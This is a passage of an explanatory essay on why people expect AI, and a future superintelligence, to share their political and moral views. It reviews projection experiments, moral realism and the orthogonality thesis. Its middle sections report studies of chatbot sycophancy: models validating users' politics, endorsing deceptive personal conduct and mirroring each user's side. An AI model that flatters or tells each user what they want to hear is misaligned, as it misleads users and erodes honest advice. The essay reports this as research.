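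| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.435 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the stranger | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.493 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the stranger | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.383 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% | 0.149 |
| Guessing two thirds of the group's average guess (0 to 100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.401 |

In every task, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

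### Giving away 100 tokens

He and colleagues distinguish two ways of going wrong. People may expect the chatbot to choose what the average person would choose, which is called anthropomorphic projection, or they may expect it to choose what they would choose themselves, which is self-projection. The researchers' formula for a person's prediction includes both:

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (chatbot's choice − average human choice).

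People anticipate a share r of the difference between the chatbot and the average person, and ρ measures how far their predictions lean toward their own choice. Someone who knew exactly how the chatbot behaved would have an r of 1 and a ρ of 0.

When participants divided 100 tokens between themselves and a stranger, they gave away 27.27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give away 31.68. It gave away 48.94. The chatbot was therefore 21.67 tokens more generous than they were, and they anticipated only 4.41 of those tokens, which makes r about 0.204. Each extra token that a participant gave away raised the prediction by about a third of a token (ρ = 0.347). According to the formula, someone who gave 50 tokens would predict

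0.347 × 50 + 0.653 × 27.27 + 0.204 × 21.67 ≈ 39.6,

and someone who gave nothing would predict about 22.2. Both guesses are too low. The person who gave 50 had chosen almost exactly what the chatbot chose, and would have done better by projecting more. To predict well enough to earn the bonus, a participant who followed the formula would have had to give away about 63 tokens.

The estimates of r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and one of them overstates how well participants predicted the chatbot's choices. In the first betting task, participants expected the chatbot to bet more than people do, but it bet far less. The estimate for this task was still 0.15 because He and colleagues use a measure that ignores the direction of the error.

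Self-projection was weakest in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. It was strongest when the stranger received double the gift. Participants also predicted how much the chatbot would give away out of 200 tokens, a task they hadn't done themselves, so they couldn't simply repeat their earlier answers. Those who had been generous in the other sharing tasks expected the chatbot to be generous in this one, but the size of their bets was a poor guide to their predictions.

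People seem to project onto chatbots almost as much as onto one another. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices, and on average the coefficients for the chatbot were 0.87 times as large as those for people. But the new participants made much better predictions. On average, they gave away 20 of 100 tokens and guessed that others gave 24.

Experience with AI didn't clearly reduce projection or improve predictions. People who used AI at least two days a week projected slightly less than others, but the difference could be due to chance. People who had tried chatbots such as ChatGPT projected slightly more than those who hadn't. Neither regular users nor paying subscribers predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately.

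If people expect a superior mind to see that they are right, participants who agreed that AI makes better decisions than humans should have projected more than the rest. The difference was close to zero (0.02). But most of the tasks had no right answer, so someone who keeps all 100 tokens may think of this as a preference rather than a conclusion that a better mind would also reach.

### Is self-projection a mistake?

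The chatbot made the same choices no matter who was predicting them, so people who made different choices and expected the chatbot to choose as they did couldn't all be accurate. But as with the sandwich boards, that doesn't make their reasoning unsound, because their own choices were some evidence, though weak, of what a chatbot trained on human writing would do.

The prisoner's dilemma allows a rough check because it offers only two choices. Participants who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate about 15 points higher than those who didn't. Suppose someone starts with no idea how common cooperation is and assigns probability s to the chatbot being like a random person. By the formula used earlier for Anna, their prediction should differ by s/3 from that of someone who made the opposite choice. A gap of 15 points corresponds to an s of about 45 percent. This is high, given that the chatbot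 cooperated a tenth of the time and people cooperated more than half the time, but it isn't absurd, since participants couldn't have known those rates. Their larger mistake was to expect the chatbot to resemble people in general.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and had it answer without reasoning first. Newer models may behave more as people expect, which would make anthropomorphic projection less of a problem. Self-projection is likely to last longer, since it concerns how people who want different things predict the same model.

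The tasks were also not political. The sharing tasks come closest, because how much people think they should give a stranger may be related to what they think the rich owe the poor. Generous participants expected a generous chatbot. Anna might well expect one that favors redistribution, but no participant in this experiment predicted a chatbot's opinion on taxes.

### Why self-projection leads to too much delegation

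People who overestimate how closely an AI shares their preferences will let it decide too often. A mathematical model by He and colleagues shows this for a person who must either study a decision, act without studying it, or hand it to an AI.

Suppose Anna wants to donate to a charity. The ideal donation for a typical person is $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $10 because some charities are better than others. Anna is more generous, so her ideal is always $12 higher. In the model, her loss is the square of the gap between the actual donation and her ideal one. She has three options:

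- She can give $62 without looking into the charity, for an average loss of 10², or 100.
- She can research the charity and give exactly the right amount. Say that the effort costs her as much as a loss of 80.
- She can let a chatbot decide. It knows how good the charity is but gives what suits a typical person, so she loses 12², or 144.

Research is the best option and delegation the worst. But if Anna's ρ is 0.4, close to the typical value in the experiment, she expects the chatbot to lean 40 percent of the way toward her own generosity. She expects a gap of only $7.20 and a loss of about 52, so she delegates and loses 144 instead of 80.

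A person whose ideal differs from the typical one by θ loses θ² by delegating but expects to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ². In this example, nobody whose ideal is more than $10 from the typical one should ever delegate, yet people up to about $16.67 away sometimes will. People further away never do, because even the loss they expect is too large. Someone $17 from the typical ideal can therefore end up better off than someone $16 away, who delegates when research is burdensome and loses 256.

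Anthropomorphic projection can make people worse off when a chatbot improves, because their trust grows by more than it should. Suppose a group of people all want the same thing, and a chatbot always misses it by $21. If they anticipate only half of this error, they expect a loss of about 110, which is worse than the 100 they would lose by giving their usual amount, so they don't delegate. If the developer then reduces the error to $19, they expect a loss of about 90 and start delegating when research costs more than that, but they actually lose 361.

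These results come from a model, and participants in the experiment could not delegate. The model also assumes that the AI treats everyone alike, though He and colleagues note that θ can stand for whatever remains after a chatbot has adapted to its user. Still, the reasoning applies beyond charity. If Anna overestimates how far an AI shares her view of fair taxation, she may be willing to give it more power over taxes than she would if she knew its aims.

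### Agreement that looks like objectivity

People also judge answers that chatbots have already given them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The first experiment that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* had 1,083 participants in four groups. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to validate their views. Another used a chatbot instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third talked to GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

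Participants considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. But a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes is not neutral. It would have told both a supporter and an opponent of gun control that they had a good case, and both would have thought it fair. This resembles the hostile media effect, except that these chatbots took a different side for each user.

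The conversations also changed people's views a little. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeing one made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The third experiment varied whether the chatbots offered facts or only validation. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment.

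Chatbots that agreed with people even raised those people's opinion of their own intelligence relative to others'. Someone who already believes that intelligent minds reach the right political conclusions might take seeing themselves as more intelligent as further confirmation of their politics.

But disagreement doesn't always make a chatbot seem biased. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts instead of politics. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, and then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also had more trust in the chatbot's competence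 and integrity.

Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective," "fair" or "honest." But according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they rated the models that didn't flatter them just as objective. These findings may differ from those of Rathje and colleagues because people have no party to defend in a quarrel with a roommate. The chatbots' instructions may also explain the difference, since a chatbot told to challenge someone's politics will probably seem more hostile than one that says what most people would say about a quarrel.

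Users may miss the flattery because chatbots phrase it indirectly. In an example from Stanford University, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model did not say the user was right, but replied that these actions, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

In one of the experiments, people who considered their adviser more objective were more convinced by its flattery and less willing to repair the relationship. But Cheng and colleagues measured this perception rather than assigning it, so people who were already sure of themselves may simply have found a supportive adviser more objective.

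People can also perceive agreement where there is little or none. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as support, so their experiments had no neutral condition. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could tell whether a chatbot had agreed with them about a political issue, but they recognized agreement more reliably than disagreement. They were especially likely to miss disagreement from a chatbot that was supposedly on their own side. The paper suggests that the chatbot's respectful tone may have made the disagreement harder to notice. A polite chatbot could therefore leave both Anna and Ben thinking it was more or less on their side.

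### A slant that both parties see

Many Democrats notice when a chatbot leans toward their own party, so people don't always mistake agreement for neutrality. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) draws on 180,126 such evaluations and concludes that Republicans and Democrats agree that nearly all the models favor Democratic views.

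Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans also saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Both parties thought the models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, leaned further left than those of any other company except OpenAI. Google's models seemed the most neutral.

This is good evidence that people can recognize a slant toward their own side, but it contradicts Rathje and colleagues less than it first seems to. The participants compared two anonymous answers, neither of which replied to anything they had said. Judging a stranger's exchange is probably easier than judging a conversation about one's own beliefs. A Democrat could also recognize that an answer about the death penalty leans left without considering it unfair, because they think the left is correct.

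Hall acknowledges that perceived slant isn't a measure of accuracy either. An answer may be factually correct and still strike people as partisan. People found the models' answers less biased when the researchers told the models to be neutral, but a neutral response to a question with a known answer could be misleading.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found more signs that people don't automatically dismiss a chatbot that disagrees with them. In the United States, 2,144 people who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, discussed one of those views with ChatGPT for three rounds. ChatGPT tried to change their minds, and 34 percent of those who received no warning abandoned the view or switched to the economists' position. Most of this group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's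 political bias, even though it had just argued against their view. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party.

Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the opposing party. The strongest version also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. This reduced the average change in opinion by 28 percent, and only 22 percent of people abandoned their view. They also wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. People's beliefs about who made a machine can therefore affect whether they listen to it, at least when it disagrees with them. But even these people changed their minds somewhat, which suggests that a machine can persuade people who have been told it is biased.

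### How often chatbots agree with their users

Today's chatbots may encourage people to expect agreement from AI by agreeing with them. Whether a chatbot agrees with its users depends on the system and the topic. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers, in which simulated users revealed randomly assigned political identities before asking a question. On abortion, GPT mirrored the views of all kinds of users, while Google's Gemma refused to take a side with anyone. Grok, from xAI, accommodated conservatives but not liberals. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time, without adopting their views, and almost never answered anyone else.

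All six systems went along with users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position whoever was asking. This fits a view that Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) attributes to the Financial Times's data editor, that AIs tend to push users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment.

Other studies differ on how common political flattery is. In *AI Pandering* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok moved toward simulated users' initial views in 60 to 90 percent of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 real users ask ChatGPT about politics from their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. In the preliminary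 results, memory moved the answers toward the user's party by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate.

The simulated users revealed their politics as they talked, while the real users asked standard questions, so ChatGPT had to rely on what it remembered about them. Penn State reports that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. People who argue about politics with a chatbot at length may therefore get far more agreement from it than the 160 voters did.

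An agreeable chatbot is poor evidence that one is right. Suppose Anna is 70 percent sure that a wealth tax would raise money, and believes that a chatbot would agree with her 90 percent of the time if she is right and 30 percent of the time if she is wrong. If it agrees, her confidence should rise to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 88 percent.

But if the chatbot agrees with 90 percent of its users regardless of what they believe, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and she should stay at 70 percent. She could discover this by asking Ben what it told him. Most users see only their own conversations, so each may conclude that a well-informed machine has considered the matter and agreed with them.

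### From a chatbot to a superintelligence

Anna would then naturally expect a more intelligent machine to agree with her for the same reasons, only with better arguments. But as Timoneda explains, chatbots learn to agree partly because human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers during training. A superintelligence might not tend to agree with people. If it did, its agreement would show that it could predict what Anna wanted to hear. A chatbot can also tell Anna that taxes are too low and Ben that they are too high, whereas a machine that set tax rates would have to disappoint at least one of them.

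The experiment by He and colleagues also differs from predictions about a superintelligence because its chatbot was choosing on behalf of a human user. Participants therefore had some reason to expect it to choose what a user would want. That reason doesn't apply when someone predicts what a superintelligence would conclude for itself.

Experience with today's chatbots could even make people expect disagreement. A Republican who thinks that current models lean left might expect a smarter one to lean further left. But if she blames that lean on the companies that trained the models, she might expect a machine intelligent enough to overcome its training to agree with her.

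## Can a more intelligent mind find moral truths?

People may expect a superintelligence to agree with them for poor reasons and still be right. Philosophers have long defended the first two claims in the expectation of agreement, that moral questions have correct answers and that more intelligence finds them. The argument needs three premises:

1. There are moral truths, as moral realists believe.
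2. Reasoning can discover at least some of these truths.
3. More intelligent minds reason better.

If all three are true, a superintelligence could find moral truths that humans have missed, though it might not act on them.

Most philosophers accept the first premise. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 academic philosophers, in which 62 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26 percent toward anti-realism. Only 23 percent of the philosophers contacted completed it.

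If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a more intelligent mind will be better at working out how to get what it wants. For the third premise to hold, that mind must also be better at working out what is worth wanting, which may be a different skill.

### How reasoning might correct partiality

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that reason supported both pursuing your own good and pursuing everyone's good equally. These principles can conflict. Hauskeller (2015) explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* that this conflict kept Sidgwick from concluding that there is only one rational answer to what we ought to do.

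In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that the conflict can be resolved in favor of impartiality. Evolution easily explains why people favor themselves and their families, since ancestors who did so left more descendants. It less easily explains why anyone would think a stranger on another continent matters as much as their own child. If careful reasoning better explains the impartial belief, that belief deserves more trust. Singer has elsewhere compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't be sure where they will get off.

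Mathematics makes it more plausible that a more intelligent mind could find moral truths. Our ancestors presumably benefited from being able to count and plan, and the same abilities let their descendants prove theorems about infinite sets, even though doing so didn't help them survive. Moral insight may be a similar by-product of a general ability to reason. If so, a machine that reasons better than we do might go further in ethics, as it might in mathematics.

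In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. He also hoped that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. But people can use the last condition to explain away any disagreement that remains. If Anna and Ben disagree, each can claim that a distorting influence keeps the other from agreeing.

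Even philosophers who share this project disagree about its conclusions. According to a review of *The Point of View of the Universe* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend a form of utilitarianism that Parfit's account of convergence leaves out.

### The problem of evolved starting points

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that natural selection has shaped the values from which people reason, and that moral realists can't explain why those values would be true. Street lists six common judgments, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we have reason to repay those who treat us well, and then reverses each one. Creatures that repaid help with harm, or preferred strangers' children to their own, would have left few descendants.

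With a different evolutionary history, people would probably have different values. If they had evolved more like lions, men might feel a duty to kill other men's children, and women might not blame them for it. If they had evolved more like social insects, they might value their own survival only when it was useful to the community.

A realist could say that natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares forming moral judgments this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If each of her six judgments is as likely to be true as its opposite, and evolution favored one of each pair regardless of which was true, the chance that it favored the true one every time is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent.

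The realist could instead say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who feel they ought to protect their children tend to do so, which helps the children survive whether or not the feeling corresponds to a moral fact.

A superintelligence could reflect far more than any human, but more reflection may not correct mistaken value judgments. Street points out that we can only assess some value judgments by relying on others. If most of them are mistaken, this is like cleaning contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

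A machine has no evolutionary past, but if it learns its values from human writing, it will inherit many of ours. If its training gives it different values, a realist still has to explain why that training would lead it to moral truth. Greater intelligence would help the machine notice contradictions among its values, but consistent values can still be wrong.

Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that evolved attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can answer Street whether or not a given moral claim is true. If it is true that pain is usually bad, evolution gave us a correct belief by making us averse to pain, and the odds of 1 in 64 were misleading because they treated the truth as a coin toss. If it is false, our values are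 badly mistaken, and a realist should accept that. This shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it doesn't help us find out whether pain is bad.

Another reply is that Street's argument applies too widely. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, describes the worry that if evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief. That conclusion is hard to accept, because it would mean that whether evidence gives us a reason to believe something depends on our attitudes. But accurate beliefs about the width of a ravine obviously helped our ancestors survive, and it is less obvious how accurate beliefs about justice would have helped them.

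De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept part of Street's evolutionary argument and use it against partiality, but hold that impartial concern survives. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, objects that the argument threatens impartial concern too, because concern for everyone's good requires a view of what is good or bad for people. Evolution can explain our conviction that suffering is bad at least as easily as it explains our love for our children, so Kahane thinks that if the argument defeats partiality, it also defeats that conviction. One might answer that anyone who has been in pain knows directly that it is bad, but this would help a machine only if it could suffer or had reason to trust those who do.

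### Disagreement among philosophers

If reasoning reliably led to moral truth, people who reason about morality for a living should be converging on it. Bourget and Chalmers found little sign of this:

| Question | Philosophers who accepted or leaned toward each answer |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Which political philosophy is right? | Egalitarianism 44%, communitarianism 27%, libertarianism 13%, other 21% |
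| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, animal products but not animals 27%, neither 18%, other 10% |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge to save five others? | No 56%, yes 22%, other 22% |

Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and consequentialism from outcomes. Respondents could accept more than one answer, so the figures can total more than 100 percent. Even if the most popular moral theory is correct, 63 percent of these philosophers neither accepted it nor leaned toward it. They disagree about political philosophy in much the same way as Anna and Ben.

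An optimist can reply that all these philosophers have human brains, and that hard questions in mathematics stayed open for centuries before someone found a proof. Disagreement about the foundations of a subject also needn't prevent progress in it. In the same survey, 38 percent of philosophers thought abstract objects such as numbers exist and 42 percent thought they don't, yet neither side doubts that there are infinitely many primes.

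But in ethics the disagreement extends to everyday questions such as whether to eat meat. Specializing in ethics doesn't seem to settle such questions. About 49 percent of specialists in normative ethics favored vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45 percent of all respondents, and part of this small difference may come from who chooses to specialize. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat their results as a guide to the truth, because they aren't sure that philosophy tends toward the truth.

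Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, returns to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument and recommends a more skeptical method, partly because equally capable thinkers disagree. A superintelligence might have less reason to worry about disagreement from humans, which it could attribute to their limitations, than about a second superintelligence, trained differently, that reached the opposite conclusion.

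### Checking a moral answer

Should anyone believe that eating meat is wrong only because an AI gave that answer? *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses a related puzzle raised by the philosopher Sarah McGrath. Nobody objects if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him, but something seems wrong if John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he considers a moral expert, told him. Yet if there are moral facts, some people should know them better than others, and it should be reasonable to take their word for it.

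The paper's answer is that we usually have no reason to think the supposed moral expert is better placed than we are. The puzzle also arises only between people who know the same facts and think equally clearly. It is normal to ask a better-informed friend which charity saves the most lives, or to ask a less biased colleague to help grade the paper of a student one dislikes. A superintelligence would know more than Anna and might be less biased, so she could reasonably defer to it on many questions with a moral side. The difficult case is a disagreement that remains after she has learned the same facts and corrected her biases.

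She would then need evidence that the machine is good at morality itself. Luc can test a geographer by traveling to Tartu, and anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather. But Cholbi argues that the conditions for identifying a moral expert depend on moral theory. If so, Anna and Ben would each look for a machine that meets the standards of their own theory.

Anna and Ben could test the machine on questions they agree about, such as whether slavery was wrong. But suppose they think it equally likely that the machine weighs equality as Anna does or as Ben does. Either kind of machine would condemn slavery, so even after 20 correct answers like this, the odds would still be even. To tell which kind they have, they would need to ask questions on which they disagree, and they can't agree which answers to those are correct.

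A realist may answer that this standard is too strict, because no subject has a fully independent check. For example, we can't check our senses without using them. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes the view that we have a moral sense, which lets us see that causing pain is bad much as we see that something is red. However, people with normal eyesight agree on which objects are red or blue, and wavelength measurements support their judgments, while political opponents disagree about which policies are just and have no comparable measurement.

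The comparison with mathematics has a similar problem. A computer can check every step of a proof, but it has to assume the axioms. It could check a moral argument in the same way, and Anna and Ben would still disagree about the axioms. Mathematicians who prefer different axioms for geometry can study both systems, but a country has to choose one tax law.

### Ideal observers and different starting values

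Some philosophers define moral truth as what an ideal agent would think or want, which avoids the question of how we could detect independent moral facts. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact, vividly imagines everyone's experiences, is impartial, calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Michael Smith held in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

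A superintelligence resembles Firth's observer, which may be why some people find it natural to treat one as a moral authority. But Firth's observer is otherwise a normal person, and a superintelligence might not be. For example, a perfectly informed and impartial social insect might approve of sacrificing any individual for the colony. Even two human observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently, as Richard Brandt objected soon afterward.

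Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about a tax that would give each poor household $600 a year and cost an equal number of rich households $1,000 each. Anna at first underestimated the cost to the rich and Ben overestimated it, but both now know the true figures. Anna thinks a dollar matters three times as much to a poor household as to a rich one, so she weighs a benefit of 3 × 600 = 1,800 against the cost of 1,000 and supports the tax. Ben thinks it matters only 1.2 times as much, so he counts the benefit as 1.2 × 600 = 720 and opposes the tax.

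People will support the tax if they use a ratio above 1,000/600, or about 1.67, and oppose it if they use a lower one. If research showed that poor households would gain $900, Ben's figure would rise to 1,080 and he would change his mind. Better information can therefore produce agreement, but only if both people's ratios end up on the same side of the threshold. The ratio depends partly on facts, such as how much happier an extra dollar makes a poor family, and partly on how much priority Ben gives to people who are badly off, or to owners' rights. It is hard to see which fact or rule of logic would force a consistent person to change those priorities.

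Smith expected rational argument to close such gaps, and thought that if it couldn't, there would be no reasons of the kind he described. Street accepts that argument might not close them. On the view she describes, a person's reasons depend on which of her judgments would survive if she made them all consistent. Two people who start with different values could then both reason perfectly and reach different conclusions, and each would be right about her own reasons.

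Christine Korsgaard offers a reason to expect minds that start with different values to reach the same moral conclusions. As *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains, she argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, the rule of acting only on principles one could will everyone to follow. If she is right, the rule binds machines too, wherever their other values came from. But the rule is very general, and Anna and Ben could probably both will their tax policies for everyone.

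### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, applied the idea of an idealized agent to AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he proposes that an AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred won't just hand him box A. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as something Fred wants on reflection, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

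The AI would make this kind of prediction for everyone and act where the results agree. It would consider how strong and clear each preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one particular future.

The proposal doesn't depend on moral realism. Yudkowsky doubts that there is a single grand theory of morality to discover, but if some moral argument would convince every open-minded person, the extrapolation should find it.

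The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge as one of the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky anticipated this, and wanted the system to leave options open when it couldn't predict what people would decide and to shut down safely if the predictions became too chaotic. He acknowledged that different reasonable definitions of what people would want might lead to different stable results. If so, the programmers would influence the outcome by choosing a definition, even if they tried to keep their politics out of it. Yudkowsky called his essay on the proposal obsolete within two days of writing it, partly because he had confused a procedure for choosing humanity's future with a description of a pleasant one.

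Yudkowsky also noticed that people with opposite beliefs could easily support the proposal. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who worry about building their own mistakes into an AI. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position, and decide that he should extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. They happily follow the same advice because they expect that anyone who learns and thinks enough will accept Islam. Yudkowsky jokes that he wouldn't want them to discover in advance that everyone ends up an atheist.

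This is useful for stopping people from fighting over an AI, since each side can agree to the same procedure. But they agree only because they make incompatible predictions about the result. If the terrorists and Yudkowsky could read the result before switching the machine on, at least one side would probably want to stop.

Letting someone inspect the result wouldn't fully solve the problem. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who could veto it, but points out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. So a judge's horror wouldn't show whether the machine or the judge was badly mistaken.

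### Which changes reveal the "true self"

Predicting what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be requires some idea of who they are deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think everyone's "true self" is good, and that they use their own moral values to decide what it is like. In the part of the research on politics, 201 participants read about people who had changed their beliefs or behavior, then judged whether those people's true selves had emerged.

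*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated this with 803 Americans. In four of the stories, someone changed in a conservative direction, for example from atheist to religious or from unpatriotic to patriotic. In the other four, the change was in a liberal direction, for example from denying global warming to supporting the environment or from sexist to egalitarian. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling for the change.

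| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals thought that liberal changes revealed more of the true self, and conservatives thought the same of conservative changes. The effect was much larger than in the original study, perhaps partly because Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independents instead of making everyone choose a side.

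The two groups differed by 1.74 points on the conservative changes but only 0.54 on the liberal ones. The liberal changes included a greedy person becoming generous and someone who had vandalized abortion clinics no longer doing so, which many conservatives would also welcome. People may therefore agree about some of what humanity would want on reflection, especially where their values already overlap.

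Nobody in these studies predicted what an AI would conclude or what anyone would believe with more knowledge, but the results suggest how readers of Yudkowsky's proposal might imagine its outcome. Anna may imagine that a wiser Ben would discover his underlying concern for equality, while Ben imagines that a wiser Anna would admit how much she values independence. Each would then think the other had finally become their true self, and neither would see this as a victory for their own side.

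### If both parties are wrong

A superintelligence that found the moral truth might condemn things that Anna and Ben both take for granted. Most supporters of every large political party eat meat. If a pig's suffering counts as much as similar suffering in a human, as Singer has long argued, then the left and the right have both supported an enormous wrong, and their dispute about taxes is minor by comparison. The 45 percent of philosophers who favored vegetarianism or veganism may be mistaken, but their view is common enough among people who study such questions that neither side can rule it out.

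Yudkowsky suggests other practices that later generations might see the way we see slavery, including keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-produced tools. Some of these sound ridiculous, but people in the past would have found some of our moral convictions ridiculous. Like the landowner of 1700, Anna has little reason to expect the answers to match the politics of her time.

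She might settle for being closer to the truth than Ben, and perhaps she is on taxes. But she wants to tax large fortunes to help the poor in her own country, which may be among the richest in the world. A machine that gave equal weight to everyone's good could agree with her about the tax and then send all the money abroad.

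## Would knowing a moral truth change what a machine pursues?

A burglar can know that burglary is wrong and still do it. Similarly, a superintelligence might discover that someone's view on taxes is morally correct and still not act on it. People who expect such a machine to share their politics must therefore assume that learning moral truths would change what it pursues. The orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason to doubt this.

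### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have "more or less any final goal" whether its intelligence is low or high. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step toward something else. A superintelligence could use its planning skill to cure diseases, count the grains of sand on an island, or make as many paperclips as possible.

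The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed 20 years to check what its goal was couldn't function. In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, partly because of goals like these. He therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to be workable and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. For machines that people could build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their goals very little.

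These are claims about what is possible, so intelligence and good values could still go together in practice. A truck of any size can be any color, but most fire trucks are red because fire departments order them that way. Myers and Everett cite evidence that today's more capable AI systems tend to match human moral intuitions better, but add that a capable model without safety training doesn't show the same alignment.

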